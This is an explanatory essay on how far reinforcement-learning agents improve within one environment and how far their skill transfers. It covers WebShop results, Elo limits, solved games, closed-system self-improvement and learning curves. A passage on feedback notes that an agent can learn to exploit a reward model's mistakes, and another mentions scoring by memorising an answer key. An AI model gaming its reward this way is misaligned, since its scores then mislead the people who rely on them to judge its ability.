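# Training in a single environment: how far an agent can improve, and how far its skill transfers

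## What the question asks, and what a reader needs to know first

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, attempts a task and receives a score, and an algorithm then adjusts the agent to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent practises in an environment, which determines what the agent observes, what it can do, how its actions change things and how its attempts score. An environment can be a board game, a copy of a website or a bank of mathematics problems.

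WebShop, a simulated online shop, is a typical one: the agent gets a customer's request, searches the catalogue and picks a product. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a language model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) in this shop and nowhere else. Its average score there rose from about 29 to about 87 out of 100. In four other environments, where it had not practised, it gained about 5 points on average, and in one of the four, a simulated household, it got slightly worse. (The shop gives partial credit, so a score of 87 does not mean that the agent gets 87% of its purchases right.)

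This case raises the questions of whether the agent's score of 87 can keep rising with more practice and whether its skill is useful outside the shop. The answers can differ widely. Here, the held-in gain (improvement in the training environment) was 58 points, while the held-out gain (improvement in other environments) was 5. A steep learning curve from the shop is good evidence of improvement there. People who argue that RL will make agents generally capable sometimes cite such curves, but the curves are not enough to support that claim.

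### How the training works

The agent in the shop works in turns. It reads the request and the current page, takes an action such as a search or a click, sees the resulting page, and continues until it finishes or runs out of turns. The language model is the agent's policy, which is the rule for choosing its actions. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Xi and colleagues write the policy as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, and the rollout as $\tau$. At the end of a rollout the environment returns a reward $R(\tau)$ between 0 and 1, and the aim of training is to find the parameters that maximize the average reward over all rollouts.

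The textbook way to do this is the policy gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the average reward, $a_t$ is the action at turn $t$ and $s_t$ is everything the agent has seen and done up to then. Each term in the sum is the change that would make one action more likely in that situation, and the reward multiplies it. A rollout that earned 1 therefore raises the probability of every action in it, while one that earned 0 has no effect. The algorithm takes a small step in the resulting direction, the changed policy produces new rollouts, and the process repeats. Because this plain version is noisy, Xi and colleagues used a variant, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), with eight rollouts per task. Barber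 and Denain, who interviewed people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build environments, explain that GRPO compares attempts at the same task and favours what the more successful ones did.

A single score at the end of a successful attempt reinforces its useful and wasted steps equally. An agent on a long task also learns nothing until it has produced a solution for grading, as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The usual remedy is a value function, which estimates how well the attempt is going while it is still under way. For example, a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends.

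Much current training relies on verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program can compute. NVIDIA's developers' guide, *Mastering Agentic Techniques*, lists exact mathematical answers, passing software tests and simulator outcomes as things a program can check. Because no person has to mark the work, developers can run rollouts in bulk, and NVIDIA generated about 1.2 million of them for one of its models. The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* adds that a thousand agents must also be able to start from identical copies of the same situation, which is easy with a software project and impossible with Amazon's real checkout page. Developers therefore build copies of shops and office programs. The agent cannot learn from anything the copy leaves out, and the update is not influenced by anything the grader fails to measure.

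How much an agent knows at the start matters as much as the training loop. A game-playing agent may start with no skill. According to the encyclopedia article *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero taught itself without any human games. It learned through self-play, in which the agent plays against itself. DeepMind then generalised the method in AlphaZero, which also played chess and shogi. But AlphaZero learned each game separately, with a separate network, and the Go network could not have processed a chess position. An agent of this kind learns nearly all its skill from its environment, and almost none of that skill transfers to other environments.

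A language model begins RL after pretraining, in which it learns to predict a very large amount of human text. The base model is the model as it stands before the RL under discussion. It already has some skill, since it scored 29 points in the shop before practicing there. It can also read the instructions of an environment it has never seen, so what it learns in one environment could carry over to another. This head start makes the gain from RL harder to interpret. A Go network that starts at random and goes on to beat a master clearly got its ability from training, but when a language model's score rises from 29 to 87, part of the rise may come from doing reliably what it could already do occasionally.

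### What "unbounded" can mean

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. The company is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning (RL), according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). In City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, Silver describes self-taught systems as "something that can just learn and learn and learn forever". This claim can mean at least three different things.

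It can mean a score without a maximum. Some video games count points for as long as play continues. In WebShop, a rollout earns at most 1. The score is the average reward times 100, so it cannot exceed 100, and an agent at 87 can gain at most 13 more points. Even when a score has no maximum, a rising score need not reflect rising skill. An agent that has found a safe loop worth ten points a lap can double its score by running twice as long.

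It can mean strength that keeps growing against other agents. The common measure is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, the expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The Elo formula predicts a score of 50% for equal players, about 64% for a player who leads by 100 points, about 91% for a lead of 400, and about 99% for a lead of 800. It uses only the difference between ratings, so a rating has meaning only relative to the opponents it was earned against. Adding 1,000 points to everybody would change no prediction. The formula also sets no upper limit. If each new version of an agent scores 91% against the one before, the rating rises by about 400 points per version. Adding up these gains assumes that strength lies on a single scale, which may not be true. A version that has specialised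 in beating its predecessor may lose to a much older one, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent rated only on games against its own past versions may therefore look stronger than it would against other opponents.

It can also mean a range of tasks that keeps widening, which is what Silver wants. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* describes his goal as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

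Evidence for any one of these does not establish the others. A Go program could gain rating points for years and never learn to play chess, and an agent could add new tasks every week while staying mediocre at all of them. Ravi Mhatre, a partner at one of the firms that invested in Ineffable, told City AM that Silver's career amounts to an argument for scaling intelligence without human priors. Silver's programs have beaten the world's best players at Go and the video game StarCraft, which is impressive evidence that an agent can grow stronger within a game but much weaker evidence that it can master a widening range of tasks. Ineffable plans to train agents in simulated environments. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, who wrote with Silver in favour of agents that learn mainly from experience, argue that the world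 is far more complex than any simulator. If they are right, an agent confined to one simulator will run out of new things to learn there, however strong it becomes.

### Near and far transfer

Skill transfers when what an agent learns on practised tasks carries over to others. Transfer is near when the new task closely resembles the practised one, as when an agent trained on one set of shopping requests gets another set in the same shop. It is far when the two tasks share little, as with shopping and household chores. There is no sharp line between near and far, and tasks can be alike in some ways but not in others. Xi and colleagues distinguish the background knowledge an environment requires, the form of the agent's observations, and the actions available to it. A second web shop with different buttons would require similar knowledge but less similar actions. A claim of transfer is therefore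 hard to assess without knowing which environments the agent was tested in and what they had in common with the one it was trained in.

### Ceiling, asymptote and plateau

Learning curves flatten, and people use several words for the level where this happens as if they meant the same thing. The ceiling is the best score any agent could reach in the environment, so it depends only on the environment. In WebShop it is at most 100, and it would be lower if some requests had no fully matching product.

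The asymptote is the level that a fitted learning curve approaches. It applies to one fixed model, one training method and one set of tasks, and changing any of them may move it. It is also an estimate, and one made early in training can be badly off. A plateau is a stretch of training in which the score stops rising, whatever the cause. The agent may have reached the ceiling, but it may also have stopped exploring, or the remaining tasks may be too hard for it to succeed at even once. In the last two cases, the score might start rising again after a change to the training.

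Results from the shop show why the difference matters. The seven-billion-parameter model finished at 86.5, but Xi and colleagues also trained a three-billion-parameter model, on the easy tasks first and then the hard ones, and it reached 88.7. The gap is small and may be partly due to chance, but taken at face value it means that 86.5 was not the ceiling, as someone looking only at the first run might have thought. Mistaking a plateau for the ceiling leads people to give up on training that could still improve the agent. The opposite mistake, treating a curve that has not flattened yet as proof that no ceiling exists, is at least as common in claims about unlimited improvement.

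### Why the question is live in 2026

AI laboratories are spending heavily on RL, but they disagree about how well the resulting skills generalise. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, head of product at Scale AI, says that more than half of the company's training work now involves RL. Scale AI supplies training data to several laboratories. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, attributes 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models to RL and other training on top of an unchanged base model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that the aim of building many environments is generalisation, and that nobody needs to cover every skill. Sutskever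 thinks that today's models generalise far worse than people do. He compares them to a student who has spent 10,000 hours on competitive programming, and he would expect that student to have a poorer career than a classmate who did well after 100 hours. Rane, whose company sells RL services, says that some generalisation happens but also speaks of "fundamental limitations".

The two sides disagree less about training in a single environment than this suggests. Amodei compares RL to early language models, which trained on a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other text. Their successors did better because they trained on a broad sample of the internet, and he expects RL to improve in the same way as the range of tasks grows. The optimistic case therefore depends on training across many tasks, and gives little reason to expect the same result from long training in one environment. *The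 next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* calls it an open empirical question whether even thousands of environments will produce a general agent.

Anyone judging a claim about further training should start with the limit set by the environment, since no amount of practice can take the agent past it. The next step is to examine the learning curve and how far a projection of it can be trusted. If the curve has flattened, the reader should find out why, because some causes can be fixed. The reader should also check whether the gains so far are new ability or greater reliability, and whether the tasks are still hard enough to teach the agent anything. Only then should they measure what transfers to other environments, looking closely at games and mathematics, for which people make the largest claims of general benefit. Together, the answers determine whether the next round of training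 should use the same environment or new ones.

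## Work out what limit the environment itself sets

The scoring sets the limit in WebShop, as it does in many environments for language models. A bank of 1,000 mathematics problems has a maximum score of 1,000, which an agent could reach by merely memorising the answer key. The real limit can be lower than the nominal one. If 30 answers in the key are wrong, an agent that solves every problem correctly scores 970, and further training on the bank can only teach it to reproduce the errors.

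In games the limit comes from logic, and it holds even when nobody knows where it lies.

### Perfect play

In one very small game, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever has no stone left to take loses. With one or two stones in the pile, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three, either move leaves one or two, so the other player wins. With four or five, the player to move can leave three and win. The pattern repeats for larger piles, so the player to move loses exactly when the pile is a multiple of three, and perfect play means leaving a multiple of three whenever possible. An agent that has learned this has nothing more to learn from the game, however many more times it plays.

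The same method of working backwards applies to any game in which two players move in turn, both see everything, chance plays no part and play must end. The first step is to label the final positions as wins, losses or draws. A position one move earlier is a win for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and otherwise a draw. Working back one move at a time in this way eventually labels the opening position. A player who follows the labels gets at least the labelled result against any opponent. Checkers, chess and Go qualify, provided the rules prevent endless repetition.

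Games with hidden cards or simultaneous moves also have a limit, but the best strategy may have to be random. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option with probability one third guarantees an average score of one half against any opponent, and no strategy can guarantee more.

The labelling argument proves that a perfect strategy exists, but finding one takes computation, and so far researchers have done this only for relatively small games. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) showed that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to label one by one. They built a database of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until the lines needed for the proof reached the database. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello Is Solved*, claims the same result for Othello, which has roughly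 10²⁸ positions. This result is best treated as provisional, since it appeared as a preprint and rests on a very large computation that others would have to check.

Nobody has solved chess or Go, but the existence proof still applies to both. An agent's strength at Go therefore has a limit, though nobody knows how far today's best programs are from it.

### How far ahead a perfect player can get

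A limit on play is also a limit on ratings. Solving the Elo formula for the lead $d$ that goes with an expected score $E$ gives

$$d = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{E}{1-E}$$

Suppose an opponent still takes 5% of the points from a perfect player, for instance by drawing one game in ten and losing the other nine. The perfect player's expected score is then 0.95, and its lead is $400 \times \log_{10}(0.95/0.05)$, or about 512 points. No amount of further training can increase that lead, because there is no better play to learn. The cap depends heavily on how much the opponent salvages:

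| Share of the points the opponent still takes | Perfect player's lead (Elo points) |
|---|---|
| 25% | 191 |
| 10% | 382 |
| 5% | 512 |
| 1% | 798 |
| 0.1% | 1,200 |

These figures can be used to test a forecast. Suppose an agent leads a fixed reference program by 400 points, and its developer expects it to gain another 100 points a month for a year. The lead would then be 1,600 points, and the reference program would score one point in 10,000 games. If that program is good enough to hold a sound draw once in every hundred games, the forecast is impossible regardless of the training method.

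The cap applies to one opponent at a time, and against weak opponents it is too high to be informative. A program that plays Go at random has a tiny chance of choosing a perfect move every time. The usual rough estimates for Go are 250 legal moves per turn and 75 turns for each player, which make that chance about 1 in 10¹⁸⁰. This would cap a perfect player's lead over the program at about 72,000 rating points. The range of strength in Go is therefore finite but far wider than any rating list covers.

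Perfect play also doesn't always earn the highest score. A perfect checkers player can settle for a draw in a position where a riskier move would have confused a weak opponent and won. An agent that trains against one fixed program may learn that program's weaknesses and score more than a perfect player would. The highest possible score in that environment is what the best counter-strategy to that program would earn, and an agent can approach it and still be beatable by other opponents.

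### A used-up benchmark is not a used-up subject

However good a mathematical agent becomes, there will be statements it cannot settle. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Programming is similarly open-ended, because people keep wanting software that does new things or does existing things faster. But an agent that practises on a fixed set of problems in either field can still run out of problems to solve.

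Recent results in mathematics show how different the two limits can be. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems published by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to the technology outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, though on a slightly different set of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a correction that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut the tier from 50 problems to 43. Because of the errors, even a perfect mathematician would not have scored 100% on the old set. After the correction, Astra solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between strong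 systems.

Tier 4 is used up as a benchmark, but there is more left to do in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* along with 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many of them come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors. Even if many turn out to be wrong, a model that can write hundreds of new results evidently had more to do in mathematics than answer the 43 questions of Tier 4.

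OpenAI trained these models on broad collections of text and on many kinds of task, so this does not count as a success for training in a single environment. The manuscripts show that further progress in the subject is possible, but not how much of it an agent would make if it started from its base model and practised only on one bank of problems.

The limit is harder to see when the opponents also learn. If two copies of an agent train against each other, each keeps scoring about 50%, whether they are improving quickly or have stopped improving. Distinguishing these cases requires games against fixed outside opponents.

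### What a closed system needs

Some environments have no apparent limit, but could an agent trained only inside one keep improving? A closed system is a training set-up that receives no new information from outside once training has started. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) gives the most direct argument that such a system can improve very far. It is a position paper and contains no experiments.

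Schaul places an observer outside the system. The observer decides what counts as good performance but cannot pass any judgement back in, so the agent has to learn from a stand-in inside the system, such as a reward function. He claims that the agent can master any desired capability if it meets three conditions:

- **Feedback.** The internal reward must carry enough information to learn from, and it must stay aligned with what the observer wants throughout training.
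- **Coverage.** The agent produces its own experience, so that experience must keep including everything the observer cares about. Accurate feedback does not ensure this, because a reward for good behaviour is no help if the agent never tries it.
- **Scale.** The agent needs enough capacity, memory and computing time.

He then sets scale aside because computing power has kept growing, and treats feedback and coverage as the limits that remain in principle.

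His worked example is a theorem prover. The observer wants only a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The closed system contains the agent, a proof checker such as Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty list of lemmas (smaller results that help to prove larger ones). The agent earns 1 point for each new proof of a statement in the collection that the checker accepts. It may also invent statements and add them to the list of lemmas. Over time it might learn to split hard theorems into parts, collect reusable lemmas, and prove a growing share of the collection. In Schaul's example, the proved results eventually include the Riemann hypothesis, and the observer stops the system.

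The example shows that a closed system can produce knowledge it did not have at the start. It is less convincing as a forecast because it relies so heavily on scale. A program that lists all possible proofs in order of length and checks each one would also eventually find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if one exists. But it would learn nothing, and the search would take far longer than anybody could wait. Finding a proof eventually is therefore a low standard for a learning system. The three conditions do not establish whether learning would shorten the search enough to make it practical in a real training run.

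The other two conditions are also harder to meet than they appear. The checker guarantees that an accepted proof is valid, but the reward is the same for an easy theorem as for a deep one, so an agent could collect points for a long time without getting closer to the observer's goal. Coverage depends on inventing the right lemmas, and the agent gets no reward for a lemma until it helps to prove something in the collection.

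Feedback is usually the condition that fails, though Schaul notes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty. Outside such subjects, he finds no current method of training language models that provides adequate feedback. Predicting the next word of human text gives reliable feedback, but the task differs from what users want, and it cannot guide a model beyond the text it has. Human ratings match what people want, but they come from outside, so the system is no longer closed. A reward model, a network trained to imitate those ratings, can be part of the system, but the agent can learn to exploit its mistakes, which become more common as the agent's outputs move away from those that people rated.

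The research literature supports him on this. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement. They found that training on self-generated data works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and works less well where it cannot. They rank the possible feedback signals from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and report that improvement is stronger with higher-ranked signals. One study in the survey shows the problem well, although it involved no training. Nine language models revised literary translations, and the revisions improved fluency and style but had a smaller and less consistent effect on whether the translations conveyed the original meaning. A single person classified the surveyed papers with the help of keyword rules, so the counts are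 approximate, but the pattern is consistent enough that this matters little.

Giving an agent more capacity does not always improve it. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies learners that can change their own design, for example by adopting a richer class of formulas whenever that improves their results on the data at hand. It proves that the standard guarantee of learning from a limited sample holds if and only if the whole range of designs the learner can reach has bounded capacity. Without a cap, each change can look like an improvement while the learner increasingly fits accidents in its data. The theorem assumes examples drawn independently from one fixed source, which self-play does not provide, so it does not directly limit a game-playing agent. But it does give a reason to doubt that an agent free to enlarge itself must keep improving.

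### How short rules can leave so much to learn

The rules of Go fit on a page, and so does a description of a self-play algorithm. An old objection to all of this is that a closed system given nothing else shouldn't be able to produce a large amount of knowledge.

Information theory appears to support the objection. In Claude Shannon's theory, the entropy $H(X)$ of a source measures how uncertain its output is, in bits. Applying a fixed procedure $f$ to that output cannot increase the entropy:

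$$H(f(X)) \le H(X)$$

By a related result, the data processing inequality, processing data cannot increase the information it contains about anything else. The same holds, up to a constant, if we measure information by the length of the shortest program that produces something. By that measure, a trained AlphaZero network contains little beyond the rules and the algorithm, because a short program that runs AlphaZero on those rules reproduces it. Yet the network takes up megabytes and plays better than any person.

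*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the puzzle to an unstated assumption in the classical measures that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer would learn nothing new from seeing perfect play in Go, because it could work that out from the rules. Anyone with less computing power can know the rules without knowing how to play perfectly.

Their measure takes the limit on computation into account. Let $X$ be some data and let $T$ be the computing time allowed. Among all programs $P$ that run within $T$ and assign probabilities to the data, find the one that minimises

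$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to record whatever the program failed to predict. For the best program $P^*$, Finzi and colleagues call the second term the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data looks random to this observer. They call the length $|P^*|$ the epiplexity, which measures how much structure the observer can extract. A sequence of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("each side half the time") does as well as any. The sequence 010101… is low in both. Data with a lot of structure to learn have high epiplexity because they need a long program.

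They tested the idea on cellular automata, which are about as simple as an environment can be. An automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, and all the cells change together at each step. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours, so there are just 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to look at a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. They did this for three rules:

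- Under rule 15, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state. After 48 steps the row is simply the original one moved along, and the models learned this almost at once.
- Under rule 30, a cell turns on if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour is on, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is on. The result looks random, and the models made no progress at all.
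- Rule 54 is rule 30 with the cell and its left neighbour exchanged. Its patterns are complicated but partly regular, and the models kept improving slowly as they received more computation.

The three environments were nearly the same size, but one had almost nothing to learn, one had no pattern an agent could learn, and one had a great deal to learn. The length of an environment's rules therefore doesn't predict how long an agent can keep learning from them, and neither does the environment's difficulty. An environment where every agent scores badly may, like rule 30, have no learnable pattern.

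What there is to learn also depends on the learner's computing power. In a further experiment with rule 54, some models had to predict the final row directly, while others could work through the steps in between. With little computation, the direct models did better, by learning more and more of the moving patterns that the rule produces. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, probably because they had learned the rule itself and could apply it. The measured epiplexity then fell sharply, because a strong enough learner needed only the short rule. Knowledge of the patterns had been a substitute for computing power. In Go, nobody has nearly enough computing power to do without such knowledge, which is one reason players keep learning from the game.

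This answers the objection, but the measure has limits. Finzi and colleagues measured datasets rather than agents in training, so AlphaZero is their motivating puzzle and not one of their experiments. Under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, they prove only that data exist whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size, which is very slow. Their evidence for large amounts of structure comes from trained networks. They also find that the structure a learner can extract from a fixed dataset levels off as computation increases. They stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what a model learns will be useful for any particular other task.

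### Whether one rich environment is enough

*Reward Is Enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the abilities people associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skill, can all arise from maximising one reward in a rich enough environment, without a separate reward for each ability. One example is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. To do this well, it must recognise good nuts, climb for them, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them.

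The argument is sound but limited, and it suggests a practical test. The test is to list what an agent would need to know to earn the maximum reward in a given environment, because the environment gives it no reason to learn anything else. For WebShop, the list includes reading requests, searching and comparing products, but not finding a mug in a kitchen. The squirrel needs its wide range of abilities because a forest makes many different demands, and a web shop makes fewer.

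Some critics object to the single reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) reply in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* that one number handles conflicting goals badly, and that agents should keep separate scores for separate aims. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that rewards of the usual kind, which depend only on the present situation and action, cannot express certain tasks. A small case shows why. An agent visits two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each, and we want it to press the same colour both times. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards for each button in the first and second room. Then

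$$\big[r_1(\text{red}) + r_2(\text{red})\big] + \big[r_1(\text{blue}) + r_2(\text{blue})\big] = \big[r_1(\text{red}) + r_2(\text{blue})\big] + \big[r_1(\text{blue}) + r_2(\text{red})\big]$$

The two matching choices earn the same total reward as the two mismatched ones, so the matching choices cannot both be better than both mismatched ones. A designer can fix this by letting the reward depend on the earlier press, but the need for such a fix is much harder to notice in a large environment.

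*Reward Is Enough* leaves a more serious gap for single-environment training. It describes what an agent would have to be able to do to maximise its reward, but not whether training would ever produce such an agent, or whether anyone can build an environment as demanding as a forest.

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, doubt that a lone agent in a fixed environment can improve very far. They imagine a version of Go for one player, who places black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places white stones, turns this into Go, which has challenged people for thousands of years. On this view, a lone agent can keep improving only if people keep building new and harder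 environments for it. Building them is slow, and Leibo and colleagues call their shortage "the problem problem".

They propose solving this by letting other learners supply the problems. When one player finds a better strategy, the other's old replies stop working and it has to learn new ones, which creates a new problem for the first player. They call this self-generated series of challenges an autocurriculum, but they don't promise that it will continue. If a game has few strategies, the players should settle into an equilibrium where neither gains by changing. In other games, they may cycle through the same challenges. Self-play can also collapse for practical reasons.

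Two-player Go still has a ceiling, because it is a finite game with a perfect strategy. But adding the opponent raises the ceiling from a level a beginner can reach in an afternoon to one that no person or program is known to have reached, and it provides a steady supply of problems along the way.

### Open-ended for whom, and for how long

Researchers call a process open-ended if it goes on producing things that are new and worth learning from. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give this a precise meaning. A system produces a series of artefacts, such as successive versions of an agent. An observer studies the first $t$ of them and tries to predict a later one, number $T$, with an error of $\ell(t,T)$. The system is novel if, for any $t$ and $T$, some still later artefact $T'$ is harder to predict:

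$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if studying more of the series, up to some $t'$ between $t$ and $T$, makes the prediction better:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system has both properties. A television that shows random noise is not open-ended, because it no longer surprises an observer who has learned that it is noise. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels is not open-ended either, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

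Whether a system is open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers. Its successive versions found moves that experts did not expect, people improved by studying them, and later versions still beat the people who had studied. Go's finite size does not prevent this, because human observers reach their own limits long before they exhaust the game. Hughes and colleagues also say that AlphaGo is narrow, and that this kind of self-play cannot by itself lead to discoveries that combine knowledge from different fields.

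AdA, a DeepMind agent, trained in XLand2, a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants, and the training system chose the variants from which it could learn most. AdA kept acquiring new skills for weeks, but Hughes and colleagues report that the novelty began to level off after about a month. They attribute this to a task space that was not rich enough and a network that was too small. Many of the 25 billion variants must have trained the same skills.

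### When the world is bigger than the agent

The second cause of AdA's slowdown is in the agent rather than the world, and in some environments this is the limit that matters. *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (Javed and Sutton, 2024) proposes more generally that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in a University of Edinburgh course on reinforcement learning). In an earlier talk, summarised in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), Javed drew the main consequence, which is that such an agent cannot represent the best policy even with unlimited data.

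If this is right, learning in a big world never finishes. The agent can store only part of what would be useful, and which part is useful changes as it moves around. It does best by continuing to adapt to its present surroundings and discarding what it no longer needs. An agent that stops learning after some training is left with a compromise that soon goes out of date.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the hypothesis holds for agents of any size, not just those that run on today's small computers. The paper treats the agent as part of the environment, as a computer is part of the physical world. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an unlimited grid of cells with simple rules in which one can build a working computer, and therefore an agent. The agent occupies a finite part of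 the grid, so the rest is always larger, however large the agent is. The paper proves that the agent's capacity limits how well it can keep adapting, and that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

That second result depends on the agent's goal. Lewandowski and colleagues measure success by "interactivity", roughly the ability to keep behaving in new ways that the agent can still learn to predict. An agent with this goal has to keep learning almost by definition, whereas one whose only goal is to win the stone-taking game can stop once it has learned the multiples of three.

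A simulator could in principle imitate a big world, and *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes that in a proper one, every large increase in an agent's capacity should bring a large improvement in performance. In its simplest example, the smallest error an agent of capacity $c$ can achieve is $\mathcal{L}(c) = 1/c$, so doubling the capacity always halves the error. One can therefore check whether an environment sets a limit by training agents of several sizes until they stop improving, then comparing their best scores. If the larger agents keep finishing clearly ahead, the environment still leaves room for improvement. If all of them stop at the same level, the environment may be what limits them, although a fault shared by all the runs could produce the same result.

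By this standard the web shop is a small world, since Xi and colleagues' smaller model, trained in a better order, finished slightly ahead of the larger one. Go is a big world for every agent that has played it so far, because no network could store the right move for each position. A claim that an agent kept improving for a long time is therefore much more believable for Go than for the web shop.

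## Fit the learning curve and project it

An agent has far more room to improve at Go than in a web shop, but to estimate how quickly it will improve we need the learning curve, which plots its score against the amount of practice. A buyer or developer wants to know how much practice the next gain will take. They can estimate this by choosing a formula, fitting it to the data so far and extending it, though the result often depends more on the choice of formula than on the data.

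### Practice curves in people

Psychologists had this argument first. Newell and Rosenbloom (1981), in *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice*, collected results from very different tasks, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror, reading inverted text and playing a card game. In all of them, the time people needed fell in roughly the same way:

$$T(N) = T_\infty + b\,N^{-c}$$

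Here $T(N)$ is the time taken on attempt $N$, $T_\infty$ is the time the learner approaches, $b$ is the excess over that time on the first attempt, and $c$ sets how fast the excess shrinks. Under this power law, total practice must grow by the same factor each time the excess halves. In one of their data sets, people operating a cigar-making machine kept reducing their time per cigar for about two years and about three million cigars. Their time levelled off close to the machine's shortest possible cycle, so the environment had set the limit.

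Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) replied in *The Power Law Repealed* that an individual's learning follows an exponential, $T(N) = T_\infty + b\,e^{-cN}$, so each attempt removes the same fraction of the remaining excess over $T_\infty$. They fitted both formulas to 7,910 learning series from 475 people, and the exponential fitted better in every unaveraged data set. They attributed the power law's earlier success to averaging.

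Some simple mathematics shows how averaging can do this. Suppose each person's excess falls as $e^{-\lambda N}$, but the learning rate $\lambda$ varies from person to person and itself follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/m$. The average excess is then

$$\int_0^\infty m\,e^{-m\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda N}\,d\lambda = \frac{m}{m+N}$$

When $N$ is much larger than $m$, this is close to $m/N$, a power law, although no individual learner's curve follows one. The fast learners finish early, and the tail of the average curve comes from the slow ones.

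The two formulas give very different projections. Suppose someone is 10 seconds above the fastest possible time on the first attempt and 5 seconds above it after 100 attempts. If the excess falls exponentially, it will be about a hundredth of a second after 1,000 attempts. If it follows a power law, it will still be about 3.5 seconds after 1,000 attempts and will fall to 2.5 seconds only after 10,000.

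An AI agent's score is also an average, usually over hundreds or thousands of tasks. The average can rise smoothly even if the agent learns every task abruptly, as long as it learns them at different times. A good projection of the average may therefore be useless for the one task a customer cares about.

### Ratings in board games

The best-known learning curves come from programs that taught themselves Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions of AlphaGo Zero. The smaller one took 36 hours to overtake the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The larger one started from random play and trained for 40 days, playing about 29 million games against itself. It took about three weeks to match AlphaGo Master, DeepMind's strongest earlier program, which was rated 4,858. By day 40 its rating had reached 5,185.

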